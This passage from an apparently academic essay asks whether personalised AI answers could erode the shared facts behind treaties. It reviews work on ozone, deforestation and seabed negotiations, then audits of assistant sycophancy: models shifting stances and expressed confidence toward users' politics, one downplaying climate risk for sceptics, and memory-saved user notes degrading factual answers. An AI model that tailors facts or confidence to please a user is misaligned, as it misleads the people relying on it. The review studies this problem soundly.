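Radoslav Dimitrov's *Knowledge, Power, and Interests in Environmental Regime Formation* (2003) tried to get past this dispute by examining which kinds of knowledge the parties had. It distinguished between knowledge of a problem's extent, causes and consequences, whereas previous work had mostly treated knowledge as a single thing that governments either share or lack. It compared ozone depletion with deforestation, on which governments negotiated for ten years without agreeing a treaty.

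Dimitrov used international scientific assessments to establish what experts knew about each problem and how reliable that knowledge was. He also observed UN meetings and interviewed policymakers and scientists. These additional sources are useful because an assessment can show that information was available, but not whether a government used it.

The extent of ozone loss was poorly understood when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. As Parson notes, it took scientists ten years to establish that ozone was declining worldwide, and the panel that confirmed it reported in March 1988, six months after the signing. The role of CFCs was also still in dispute. Scientists were much surer that a thinner ozone layer would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground and cause more skin cancer and cataracts. No country could prevent this by controlling only its own emissions.

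Deforestation was nearly the reverse. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had surveyed the world's forests for decades, and the main causes, such as clearing land for farms, were fairly well understood. But governments had little reliable information about how much forest loss in one country would harm people in another. Soil erosion and timber loss are largely local, and the wider effects through climate and species loss were harder to determine.

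Dimitrov concluded that reliable knowledge of a problem's cross-border consequences matters most, because governments use it to work out what they stand to gain or lose, and that knowledge of its extent and causes matters much less. Simple arithmetic shows how this could be so. Suppose ozone loss would cost a country 10, and a joint cut in CFCs would cost it 2 and prevent the loss if CFCs are to blame. The cut is then worthwhile if the chance that they are to blame is above 20 per cent. A government can therefore be very unsure about the cause and still sign, but if it has no idea whether the damage would be 1 or 100, it cannot tell how high that chance needs to be.

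Dimitrov also answers Litfin on this basis. She was right that the parties lacked agreed knowledge of the extent and causes of ozone loss, but they had reliable knowledge of its consequences. A treaty can therefore rest on shared facts even when the science as a whole is unsettled. This answer works less well against her points about framing and political interests, since reliable knowledge of skin cancer did not determine whether the cut should be 20 per cent or 50.

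Two cases are also a small sample, and these two differ in other ways. A handful of companies made most CFCs, so a treaty could address the source of the problem by changing what those companies did. Forests are harder to protect this way because millions of people clear them, on land that governments consider a domestic matter. A forest treaty might have failed even with excellent figures on cross-border harm.

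Parson describes two case studies from a 1993 collection that give some support to the broader idea that shared understanding matters. Thacher found that early agreement about the nature of the problem was crucial to cooperation on pollution in the Mediterranean, while Mortimore blamed the lack of such agreement for repeated failures in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. Neither study separates the kinds of knowledge as Dimitrov did.

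Negotiators can sometimes choose to rely on a fact they agree on. According to Litfin, the parties to the ozone treaty began after 1987 to compare policies by how much chlorine each would leave in the stratosphere, because experts agreed more about this than about the effect on ozone itself. This helped the parties avoid some of their remaining disagreements.

### Control over the scientific body

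Governments may distrust even sound findings if they had no say in how the work was done. The legal scholar Timothy Meyer examines when a scientific body should answer to the governments it advises in *Epistemic Institutions and Epistemic Cooperation in International Environmental Governance* (2013). "Epistemic cooperation" means working together to establish the facts, which states may find as difficult as working together to act on them.

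Meyer borrows from an economic theory of why companies make some things and buy others. A company can buy ordinary screws from any supplier, but it may do better to make a part that fits only its own machine, because an outside supplier would be investing in something with a single customer. A scientific record prepared for one treaty is like that part, because it has to suit that treaty's rules and procedures and is of limited use elsewhere.

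Meyer argues that when states will act only by joint decision, they may need more control over the scientists who produce the record. Every state whose cooperation is necessary can then oversee the work, which makes the record credible to all of them. But the scientists lose some independence, and a reluctant government gets a chance to delay or weaken a finding it dislikes. The record that every state accepts may therefore be less accurate than one that some would reject.

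The advice is different when each state would regulate a danger by itself once it knew the facts. The scientists should then stay separate to keep their work free of bias, and states show that they find that work credible by adopting rules based on it. The International Renewable Energy Agency works partly this way. Under its statute, it analyses its members' practices "without obligations on Members' policies".

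Meyer also cites the whaling commission, whose scientific committee became more credible after scientists from countries that do not hunt whales joined it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, is institutionally separate from the UN climate convention. Meyer (2014), in *The Role of Science in Adducing Evidence of Climate Change*, argues that the panel might influence the negotiations more if the convention controlled it directly. Many climate scientists would presumably strongly oppose this. The UN's scientific panel on AI is likely to face the same trade-off between trust and independence.

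If Meyer is right, rival governments would not adopt an assistant's figure as their common reference just because it was accurate. They cannot oversee how a foreign company's assistant reached the figure, and negotiators who insist on supervising their own scientists seem unlikely to accept that. A government looking for reasons to reject the official record might still find an assistant's contrary answer useful.

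### Which facts a varying answer could damage

Definitions and baseline years are the safest facts because they are in the treaty text. If an official gets the wrong formula for consumption from an assistant, that official and the other negotiators can look up the right one. The amounts behind a baseline are a little less secure. The Montreal Protocol sets 1986 as the baseline year but does not list each country's tonnage. Governments report those figures to the treaty's secretariat, and the parties use the reported figures regardless of an assistant's answer.

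Compliance data have similar protection when a treaty has its own inspectors or reporting rules. The protection is weaker in the weeks before inspectors report, when a government may already be deciding how to respond to an alleged violation. Agreements with no monitoring lack this protection, and many ceasefires begin without monitoring. After an airstrike like the one in the opening example, there may be no treaty body to count the dead.

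Facts about the extent, causes and cross-border consequences of a problem are the most exposed to personalised answers, especially before a treaty exists. If Dimitrov is right, a disagreement about extent or causes need not prevent an agreement. A disagreement about cross-border consequences would be more damaging. If officials in one country kept getting the answer that a neighbour's factories were making people in their country ill, while the neighbour's officials kept getting the answer that the smoke was harmless abroad, the two governments would disagree about whether there was anything to negotiate. They could still settle the matter with a joint scientific assessment, provided one of them wanted it.

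This exposure can return after a treaty is signed. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties review the science at least every four years, and new evidence about the harm can lead them to change the limits.

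## Treaties between parties who disagree about the facts

Governments often sign treaties while still disagreeing about important facts. The first premise of the argument about AI assistants is that some treaties depend on facts the parties share, so the argument has to account for such cases. Most of the evidence that disagreement blocks deals comes from laboratory experiments. The evidence that parties can reach a deal anyway comes largely from diplomatic history, where signed treaties are easier to find than failed talks.

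### Two sides reading the same file

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments they ran with colleagues on why negotiations fail. In one, from 1995, pairs of students played the two sides in a lawsuit adapted from a real Texas case. An injured motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony and other evidence. Each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, and the pair then had half an hour to settle. Delay cost both of them money, and if they failed to settle, the judge's award applied.

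The researchers varied when the students learned which side they were on. Among pairs who knew before reading the file, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of pairs who found out afterwards. When students knew their roles from the start, plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $18,500 more than defendants expected. The gap was about $7,000 when students learned their roles later.

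Such a gap can prevent a deal. If going to court costs each side 10, a plaintiff who expects an award of 50 will accept anything above 40, and a defendant who expects to lose 40 will pay up to 50, so they can settle between 40 and 50. If the plaintiff expects 70 instead, the least they will accept is 60, which is more than the defendant will pay. In general, the two sides can settle only if the gap between their expectations is smaller than their combined costs of failing to agree.

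The experiment doesn't quite fit the worry about AI assistants, because both students had identical information. They disagreed because each gave more weight to the evidence that favoured their own side. Two delegations that got the same answer from the same assistant might still disagree for this reason. To counter this bias, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) ran a later experiment in which they told students about it and had them list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Of those pairs, 4 per cent failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the pairs who did neither.

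Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found a similar pattern in simulated wage talks, where the size of both sides' biases strongly predicted how long a strike lasted. But these were students bargaining over one sum of money. Treaty delegations can trade one issue against another, and they have colleagues whose job is to find weaknesses in their position. Even in the 1995 experiment, 72 per cent of the pairs who knew their roles from the start settled.

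### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The problem for climate negotiators is instead that nobody knows how much warming would set off a catastrophe. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) models this problem with a game that 400 students in Germany played in groups of ten. Each student could put up to 20 chips into a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15.

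In some groups, everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips. If all ten students gave 15, each spent €6, got €7.50 back and avoided the loss. A student who then held back a single €1 chip would lose more than €15, so nobody who trusted the others to pay had a reason to cheat.

In other groups, a computerised wheel picked a threshold from 100 to 200 after the students had paid. Within that range, one more chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction was worth 15 cents to each of the ten students, and every chip also paid each of them 5 cents. A chip cost €1 and was worth only 20 cents to the student who bought it, although it was worth €2 to the group.

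Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided catastrophe. When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of 20 groups gave so little that catastrophe was inevitable. The other four reduced the risk only to between 80 and 93 per cent, and all four then suffered the catastrophe. Students facing an uncertain threshold had proposed higher targets than those who knew it, averaging about 167 chips, and had pledged slightly more, but they gave only about half of what they had pledged.

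Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. All ten groups that knew the threshold, but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, avoided the loss. This is in slight tension with Dimitrov's conclusion from the ozone and forest talks that knowledge of consequences matters most. However, even a €10 loss was clearly worth avoiding, whereas governments discussing forests could not tell whether the harm from abroad was large or trivial.

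In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), the same two researchers predicted that cooperation succeeds when the range of possible thresholds is narrower than a certain width and fails when it is wider. With the payoffs above, that width is about 16 chips, the point at which a €1 chip reduces the risk by enough to repay the student who buys it. Their results strongly supported the prediction. More exact science could therefore have little effect on cooperation for years, then a large one once the range is narrow enough.

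*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews this work and concludes that even a vague threshold is better than none. Another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that groups did especially badly when they did not even know the odds of each possible threshold.

All of this concerns shared uncertainty. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, every student knew the same range and watched the same wheel, whereas parties who disagree may each be confident of a different number. The game's payoffs suggest what might happen if, for example, five members of a group were sure the threshold was 140 chips and the other five were sure it was 160.

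Everyone would be better off with a target of 160, at 16 chips each, than with no deal. Members who believe 140 is enough would pay only €1 more under the higher target, and they would lose far more in a collapse. But if one of them expects the others to pay, that member can hold back all 16 chips, saving €7 and giving up €0.80, and still believe the group is safe. The two camps could therefore agree on a treaty fairly easily but then have trouble keeping it, unless they could check on each other and punish cheating.

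### Leaving a question open

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 without agreeing who owned Antarctica. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own.

Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, a government can sign without giving up its own claim or recognising anyone else's. Nothing it does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Claimants no longer had to build bases or expel rivals to protect their claims, which removed a reason to compete. The parties could then agree to keep military activity and nuclear tests off the continent and to open their stations to each other's inspectors.

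The dispute over Antarctica is mainly about legal title, although it involves facts such as who explored a coast first. The parties could leave it unresolved because none of their main duties depends on who holds title. An inspector looking for weapons doesn't need to know which country owns the land under a station. Mining would be different, because somebody has to license a mine and collect the royalties. Governments negotiated a convention on Antarctic mining in 1988, but it never came into force, and in 1991 they agreed to ban mining there instead.

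Diplomats can also choose words that each side can read in its own way. After Israel captured Sinai, the West Bank and other land in the 1967 war, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 242, which called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel has read this as allowing it to keep some of the land, since the English text does not say "the territories". Arab governments have read it as requiring withdrawal from all of the land, which fits the French text better.

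Egypt and Israel named the resolution as the basis for peace in 1978 and signed a treaty the following year. Israel returned all of Sinai, so the two governments didn't have to decide which reading was right. The dispute over the West Bank was not resolved this way, and the argument over the wording continues.

If an AI assistant gave an Israeli and an Egyptian official different accounts of what Resolution 242 requires, it would only be repeating a disagreement that the drafters left unresolved. Such ambiguity is much less useful in a limit on warheads, because someone has to count them.

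### Not knowing who will gain

The political scientist Oran Young argued that negotiators agree more easily on fair rules behind a "veil of uncertainty", when they cannot tell how the rules will affect their own country. Economists including Charles Kolstad, Michael Finus and Pedro Pintassilgo have since studied the idea in mathematical models of environmental treaties.

For example, two countries share a polluted sea, and cleaning it would cost each of them 4. Because of the currents, one country would gain 12 and the other 2, but nobody knows which would gain more. Each country expects an average benefit of 7, or 3 after costs, so both sign a clean-up treaty. If an oceanographer works out the currents before the signing, one country learns that it would pay 4 to gain 2 and refuses to sign. The clean-up does not happen, even though it would have left the two countries better off by 6 in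 total.

The lucky country could save the deal by paying the other, say, 5, which would leave each of them 3 ahead. Finus and Pintassilgo found that such payments can offset the harm from learning when the uncertainty is about who gains. But governments may find them hard to arrange, because a legislature has to approve sending the money to a neighbour.

Disagreement about the currents can help or hinder the treaty, depending on what each country believes. If each is 90 per cent sure that it is the lucky one, each expects to gain 7 and signs eagerly. If each is 90 per cent sure that it is the unlucky one, each expects to lose 1 and refuses, even though the deal is good for them jointly. Assistants that told each government what it hoped to hear would therefore make this treaty easier to sign, but trouble would follow when one government found out that it was paying to clean up the other's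 shore.

### Accepting a figure without believing it

Philosophers such as L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman distinguish believing something from accepting it. People mostly can't choose their beliefs, which respond to evidence. But they can decide to accept a claim, which means using it as a premise for some purpose. A defence lawyer who suspects that a client is guilty can still accept the client's innocence during the trial. Common factual ground requires only acceptance, so two governments can have it while privately believing different things.

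The UN conference on the law of the sea, which opened in 1973, came to rely on this distinction. Governments had to decide how much companies would pay to mine nodules, small lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Developing countries expected large profits and wanted companies to pay a lot to an international authority, while industrial countries expected modest profits and said their companies could not afford such payments. Nobody had run such a mine before, so neither side could prove the other wrong.

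Tommy Koh, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, chaired the group that dealt with finances. *The Role of Scientific and Technical Experts in Environmental Mediation* (Tohn, 1986) quotes his report that the group's financial experts could not have carried on without "an agreed framework of assumptions". The experts adopted a computer model of mining costs from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where a team under J.D. Nyhart had estimated more than 150 quantities, such as the costs of exploration and processing. When a user entered a proposed system of fees and royalties, the model calculated the rate of return a mining company could expect.

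Tohn gives three reasons why delegates trusted the model, drawing on the work of James Sebenius, who took part in the talks for the United States:

1. The MIT team had not built it for the conference, and their report barely mentioned the talks.
2. Academics, government scientists and technical staff from the mining companies had already criticised it, and the team had revised it in response.
3. Its first result pleased nobody. A return of 18 per cent was too high for the industrial countries' claim that their companies could not pay, and too low for the developing countries' hopes of vast revenues.

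Delegates had reason to distrust the model, since the US Department of Commerce had helped pay for it. Koh therefore urged the team to explain it at a seminar, which Quaker and Methodist groups hosted on neutral ground. Representatives of the European mining industry criticised the model there, which helped persuade developing countries that the Americans had not rigged it in the industry's favour.

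Norway's delegate then asked the team to test his own proposal. Under some plausible assumptions, it produced returns that Norway would have found unacceptable. India's delegate asked about the Indian proposal, which reduced profits at least as much as Norway's. Both countries changed their proposals. According to *The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982), one of the main uses of such models is to let negotiators give ground without "conceding" to an opponent, because they can say that the analysis convinced them.

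Koh's 1979 compromise did not require the two sides to agree on how profitable mining would be. Companies would pay a royalty of 2 per cent of revenue at first and 4 per cent later, plus a share of mining profits that rose from 35 per cent to as much as 70 per cent as returns increased. The MIT team tested the compromise under six sets of assumptions and found that a mine would pay the authority $258 million over its life in the least profitable case and almost $2 billion in the most profitable. Under the same terms, a government that expected large profits could look forward to large payments, while one that expected small profits could expect its companies to pay little.

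Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the conference's main committee on the seabed, complained in 1978 that delegates negotiating this way had become "mere spectators" at a contest among experts. It also helped that few people had to be persuaded directly. Koh's outline of the talks describes a move from about 140 delegations to about 30 experts and then to four final negotiators.

Most of the people who tell this story helped build the model or used it in the talks, and Tohn concedes that nobody can know whether the parties would have agreed without it. The United States later refused to sign the convention, although its objections were not about the financial terms. Governments replaced those terms in 1994, before anyone had mined the deep seabed commercially, so nobody ever tested the model's forecasts against a real mine.

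The case also complicates Meyer's argument that states acting jointly need control over the experts who produce their evidence. The delegates trusted this model partly because none of them had commissioned it. They gained a form of control afterwards by questioning its assumptions and testing their own proposals on it. Because they could watch each other do this, the results could become common knowledge among them.

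Nyhart and Dauer (1986), in *A Preliminary Analysis of the Uses of Scientific Models in Dispute Prevention*, call a model that the parties accept at the outset an "ordained model". It can settle later disputes quickly, but it may also freeze facts and interests that are still changing. The International Seabed Authority, which now regulates seabed mining, has since had to start again. It hired another MIT group to analyse payments (MIT Materials Systems Laboratory, *Development of an Economic Model*, 2022), while Chinese and German teams had their own models. A comparison from the Authority (2022) had to rely on figures that the Chinese team entered in a template, because the researchers did not have access to the Chinese model.

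### Disagreements that return after signing

A factual disagreement can stop a treaty if it makes at least one government think every available deal is worse than none. The plaintiff who expects 70 is in this position, and so is a country nearly sure that currents will carry the benefits of a clean-up to its neighbour. Parties can set a disagreement aside if none of their duties depends on it, as in Antarctica, or if they can agree on a figure to use instead of their own beliefs. The first premise therefore holds in a narrower form than the worry about assistants suggests, because treaties need the parties to accept only certain facts for certain purposes, and a government can do that whatever its officials privately believe.

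Parties can sometimes use a disagreement about the facts to reach a deal. A government that expects the ozone layer to stay intact and one that expects it to thin could agree to make cuts only if ozone falls by a set amount. Both could accept this because the first expects never to have to make the cuts, while the second expects them to happen. Parson criticises Litfin for overlooking such bargains when she treats it as nearly a truism that shared facts make a shared policy more likely.

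But Parson is also wary of these bargains. The parties have to agree in advance on the trigger and the response, and later research may show that they chose the wrong ones. They also have to agree that the trigger has occurred, and a government that wants to avoid its commitment can probably find experts to argue that the trigger has not occurred. The parties then face the disagreement they avoided at the start, as a dispute about compliance.

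The United States and Russia had a dispute of this kind over the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of testing one that could fly further than 500 kilometres, while Russia said its maximum range was 480. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, the two governments never agreed on a way to settle the question, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Russian officials presumably knew how far their own missile could fly, so this was probably not an honest difference of belief. More accurate information could still have helped allies decide whom to support.

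Egypt and Israel handled a similar problem better. Their 1979 treaty put the border along the former line between Egypt and British-ruled Palestine. When Israel withdrew from Sinai in 1982, the two governments could not agree where some of the boundary pillars had stood, including one at Taba, a small beach resort on the Gulf of Aqaba. The treaty provided for conciliation or arbitration if talks failed, and they eventually took the question to a tribunal, which ruled for Egypt on Taba in 1988. Israel had argued throughout the case that the pillar belonged somewhere else, but it handed over the resort the next year.

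## Answers that change with the person asking

If assistants fit their answers to each user, they could give the two sides of a treaty different facts, as the argument's second premise requires. Researchers have measured this personalisation with audits, in which they ask an assistant controlled questions and vary one thing, such as the user's politics. They have found a lot of personalisation on matters of opinion and much less on well-established facts, though Grok often departs from this pattern.

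### How an answer comes to fit its user

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, starts in training. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, describes the usual method. A model writes four to nine answers to the same question, and people rank them from best to worst. A second model learns from the rankings to predict which answers people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the first model until its answers score highly on those predictions. Because raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, those answers score higher, and the first model learns to agree even on subjects the raters never saw.

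Developers also have a commercial reason to leave sycophancy in their models. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that a study in *Science* found that people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the same model again.

To agree with a user, a system needs some idea of what the user believes, which people often reveal without meaning to. In Timoneda's audit, six systems each read a few remarks about a single topic and then estimated the user's overall politics. Their estimates moved in the right direction with every step from one political extreme to the other. Ordinary chats give weaker clues. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 American students to use a chatbot for two weeks, then had two models guess each student's politics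 from the conversations. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses at least somewhat accurate in 71 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45 per cent.

Memory carries such clues into later chats. In ChatGPT, it includes short notes that an internal tool writes about the user. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues studied 2,050 of these notes from 80 people who had used European data protection law to get copies of their own records. Users had asked for only 84 of the notes, and ChatGPT created the other 96 per cent without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share, 95 per cent, among 7,051 memory updates.

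Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some requests with unusual phrasing. OpenAI also states in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details without a request. But users who rely on the company's assurance that they control ChatGPT's memory may not realise how much it holds. About half of the notes contained psychological information, a category that includes a person's beliefs, desires and intentions. If an official complains to ChatGPT in March that death tolls are inflated, a note of the complaint could therefore still be stored in June.

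The system then has to judge when a note is relevant, and current models are poor at this. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to fall asleep to. People recognised irrelevant stored preferences 86 per cent of the time, while four models did so between 6 and 38 per cent of the time, with GPT-5 at 12 per cent. The preferences concerned everyday matters, but the same weakness could let a note about one subject affect an answer about another.

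### What can change in an answer

Suppose that an assistant has learned that an Israeli official distrusts reports of civilian deaths and that an Egyptian official distrusts the Israeli army. Both ask in English about the same airstrike. Their answers could differ in several ways:

1. Tone. One answer might be sympathetic and the other brisk. This makes no difference to a treaty.
2. Emphasis. One might open with the fighters among the dead and the other with the children. The officials could still agree on the toll, although they might argue about what it means.
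3. Expressed confidence. One might describe the toll of 100 as confirmed, and the other as an unverified claim. An official who gives the figure a 50 per cent chance of being right will not rely on it as readily as one who gives it 95 per cent.
4. Recommended sources. One might refer the official to the army and the other to the local health ministry. This matters once the officials discover that they disagree, because each will check the figure in a different place.
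5. Stated fact. One might give 73 and the other 100, so the officials would start the talks with different figures.

An assistant can also answer one official and decline to answer the other. Neither official could notice the difference, because each sees only one conversation.

Personalised answers most directly undermine a shared set of facts when the facts they state, or the confidence they express, change with the person asking. Most audits have measured something else, usually the political position an answer takes.

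### Users who state their views

Timoneda's audit covered 7,500 conversations between scripted users and six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The users on a given topic differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. They chatted for seven messages, revealing a view along the way, then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a straight answer without hinting at which answer they wanted. Some users asked the question without revealing anything.

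Timoneda had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score the answers from 0 to 10 and record refusals separately. Both judges were also among the tested systems, which is a little awkward, but the main results held with either judge alone.

All six systems followed the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so all can adapt. On abortion, they differed widely. GPT-5.5's average answer ranged from 8.40 for strongly liberal users to 4.82 for strongly conservative ones, on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases. Gemma refused to take a position in all 900 of its answers. Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users, but refused in 97 per cent of its answers to everyone else.

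DeepSeek's answers on Catalan independence shifted towards the user's own view, across almost the whole scale. They averaged 1.74 for people strongly in favour of staying in Spain, 3.98 for the undecided and 9.81 for people strongly in favour of independence. DeepSeek took a position in only 19 per cent of its first answers, but in at least 95 per cent once the user pressed it for one. GPT-5.5 shifted less, from 2.80 to 6.95. Mistral refused three-quarters of the time and otherwise sided with the user. Grok favoured staying in Spain whoever asked, and Claude and Gemma almost never took a side.

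Catalonia is the topic in the audit most like a dispute between governments, but the scale measured support for independence, which is an opinion. Two negotiators who disagree about independence can still agree on how many people voted for it.

Climate change was a better test of facts. A score of 10 stood for the scientific consensus that people are causing warming and that it is serious. For GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral, answers to strong sceptics and to people who strongly accepted the evidence differed by less than 0.2 points. Gemma also kept to the consensus when it took a position, but it declined to take one in nearly half of its replies to sceptics.

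Grok was the exception, with answers averaging 9.64 for users who had revealed nothing and 6.78 for strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that people cause warming but played down how serious it is, and roughly a quarter took the sceptic's side outright. If Dimitrov is right that governments most need to know how much a problem will harm them, it is bad for an assistant to change how serious it says warming is to suit the user.

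Every system, including Grok, condemned Nazism, even to a user who thought history judges the Nazis too harshly. On vaccine safety, which only GPT-5.5 scored, Grok again gave way the most, averaging 5.21 for strong sceptics and 3.71 for moderate ones. Its answer to users who had revealed nothing already scored low, at 6.98, so personalisation explains only part of this gap.

An assistant can also change while talks are under way. Timoneda tested Grok 3 with the abortion script in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. Among answers that took a position, those given to strongly liberal users averaged 9.24 for Grok 3 and 4.41 for Grok 4.3. With refusals counted as 5, the overall averages were 5.10 and 4.72, so a test that reported only the overall average would have missed most of the change.

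### Users who argue

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, found that answers changed much more. They used another AI model, rather than a fixed script, to play the users. It played five political personas, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, each in confrontational, curious and sympathetic versions. These simulated users discussed immigration, elections and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, and the researchers repeated each set-up 100 times.

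According to *AI Pandering*, the two assistants moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same factual claims. The effect was strongest for extreme and confrontational users, and some replies encouraged people to act on their views.

The finding about confidence is the most relevant to treaties, but its importance depends on the size of the difference. A drop in confidence from 95 to 90 per cent would hardly affect a negotiation, while a drop to 60 could stop a government from relying on the claim at all.

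These results seem to conflict with Timoneda's finding that most systems' answers on settled facts stay stable. What the users said explains part of the difference. Vaccine safety is the only topic that both studies cover, and GPT-5.5's answers on it barely changed in Timoneda's audit. But the sceptics in the other study made several claims that an assistant could partly accept without misstating the medical facts. One persona held that drug companies and regulators have compromising financial interests, and another that health authorities lost public trust by sending inconsistent messages.

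The studies also measured different things. Timoneda scored the position an answer took, while Bisbee and colleagues looked for movement towards the user. An assistant that first disagrees and later concedes one point has moved towards the user, even if it still supports the scientific consensus. Some of the evidence in *AI Pandering* comes from the model playing the user, which ended each chat with a codeword labelling the argument as won or not.

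The users also pressed the assistant differently. Timoneda's users asked for a straight answer, while the simulated users were told to persuade the assistant and to stop only when they had succeeded or judged it hopeless. Timoneda cites work by Nogueira and colleagues in which several turns of argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. Finally, the models differed. Bisbee and colleagues collected their conversations in January and February 2026, and at least Grok had changed by July.

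An official who looks up a casualty figure before a meeting is more like Timoneda's users, while one who uses an assistant to rehearse the delegation's case is more like the personas in *AI Pandering*. The second official should be more careful about treating the assistant's eventual agreement as evidence.

### Users who mention who they are

A single sentence about the person asking can be enough to change a model's answer to a question of opinion. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 answers from six models to questions from political surveys and tests. In some versions of the questions, the person asking first identified as a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat.

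The researchers examined 500 questions that divide the two American parties. When the person asking gave no introduction, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70 to 77 per cent of them. That share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent after a Republican's introduction and rose to between 85 and 93 per cent after a Democrat's. On the study's main measure, which compares the models' answers with those of actual voters, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

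Törnberg and Schimmel think the models may already be adapting to someone even when they aren't told who is asking. They asked the models which answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, and 75 per cent of the time the models chose the one Democrats prefer. When asked to describe this person, the models usually suggested a researcher, a pollster or an academic. The researchers acknowledge that a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what causes it. The models also had less room to move left because their answers already leaned that way. Still, the answer a model gives an anonymous tester may not reliably show what it would tell a diplomat.

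In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested whether political views stored in one chat affect answers in another. They opened new ChatGPT accounts and stored opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, using memory in some tests and a settings box where users can describe themselves in others. Then they started new chats and asked eight questions about other subjects.

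ChatGPT saved none of the opinions when the researchers simply repeated them ten times. It began saving them only after the researchers gave reasons and answered its follow-up questions. Its later answers then reflected those opinions. Users with Republican views saw the words "economy" and "local" more often, while those with Democratic views saw more of "democracy" and "global". Even when answers covered the same topics, they gave different reasons. These differences are mostly in emphasis, and with only eight questions, some of them could be chance.

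Jain and colleagues at MIT and Penn State measured the effect of memory more systematically. They had a model condense the 38 students' two weeks of chats into memory profiles, then compared answers with and without the profiles. One task used ten accounts of personal conflicts from an online forum whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the writer was in the wrong.

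With no information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30 per cent of the time. Adding a memory profile raised this by 45 percentage points, compared with 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which the researchers suspect had more influence than the information itself. If so, a company could reduce the problem by rewording the instruction.

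In the other task, models used the full conversations to suggest policies on subjects such as immigration and trade, and the students rated how well each suggestion matched their own politics. The match improved only when a model had guessed the student's views correctly, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Neither task included factual questions.

### When a user's history makes a factual answer wrong

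In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) looked for factual questions that a model answers correctly without the user's history but incorrectly with it.

Their test, PFQABench, has 1,000 questions for 500 users, each with a long record of past chats. Half of the questions are about the user, so a model needs the record to answer them. The other half are factual and have the same answer for everyone. For each user, the researchers chose a factual question that resembled something in the record but could not be answered from it. A comparable case would be an official who has often discussed one airstrike with an assistant and then asks about another in the same city.

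The researchers tested three small open models with four ways of supplying the user's history. The models answered between 8.8 and 40.4 per cent of the factual questions correctly, depending on the combination. In a further test with retrieved chats, accuracy fell as the researchers included more of the user's history.

An official using a current assistant should expect far fewer errors than this. The researchers chose the questions to confuse the models, which had at most 14 billion weights, a small number by current standards. The researchers also told the models to answer from the relevant chat history, even though it did not contain the answer.

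The researchers then simulated what people might learn from a personalised assistant. Very small models played students and asked larger models about 100 facts they did not know. Students with personalised teachers ended up 10.5 per cent less accurate on average. But the researchers told the ordinary teachers to explain the answer in detail, step by step, and told the personalised ones to be concise. The history may therefore account for only part of the gap.

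Sun and colleagues argue that the errors occur because the user's history disturbs the model's recall of facts. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Adding the user's history changes these numbers. The researchers argue that the changes affect factual answers as well as personal ones because the two rely on overlapping parts of the list. In one model, the history had shifted the numbers in the final layer further when the answer was wrong than when it was right. That fits their explanation, although a larger shift could also result from giving a different answer.

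Their correction works while the model is answering:

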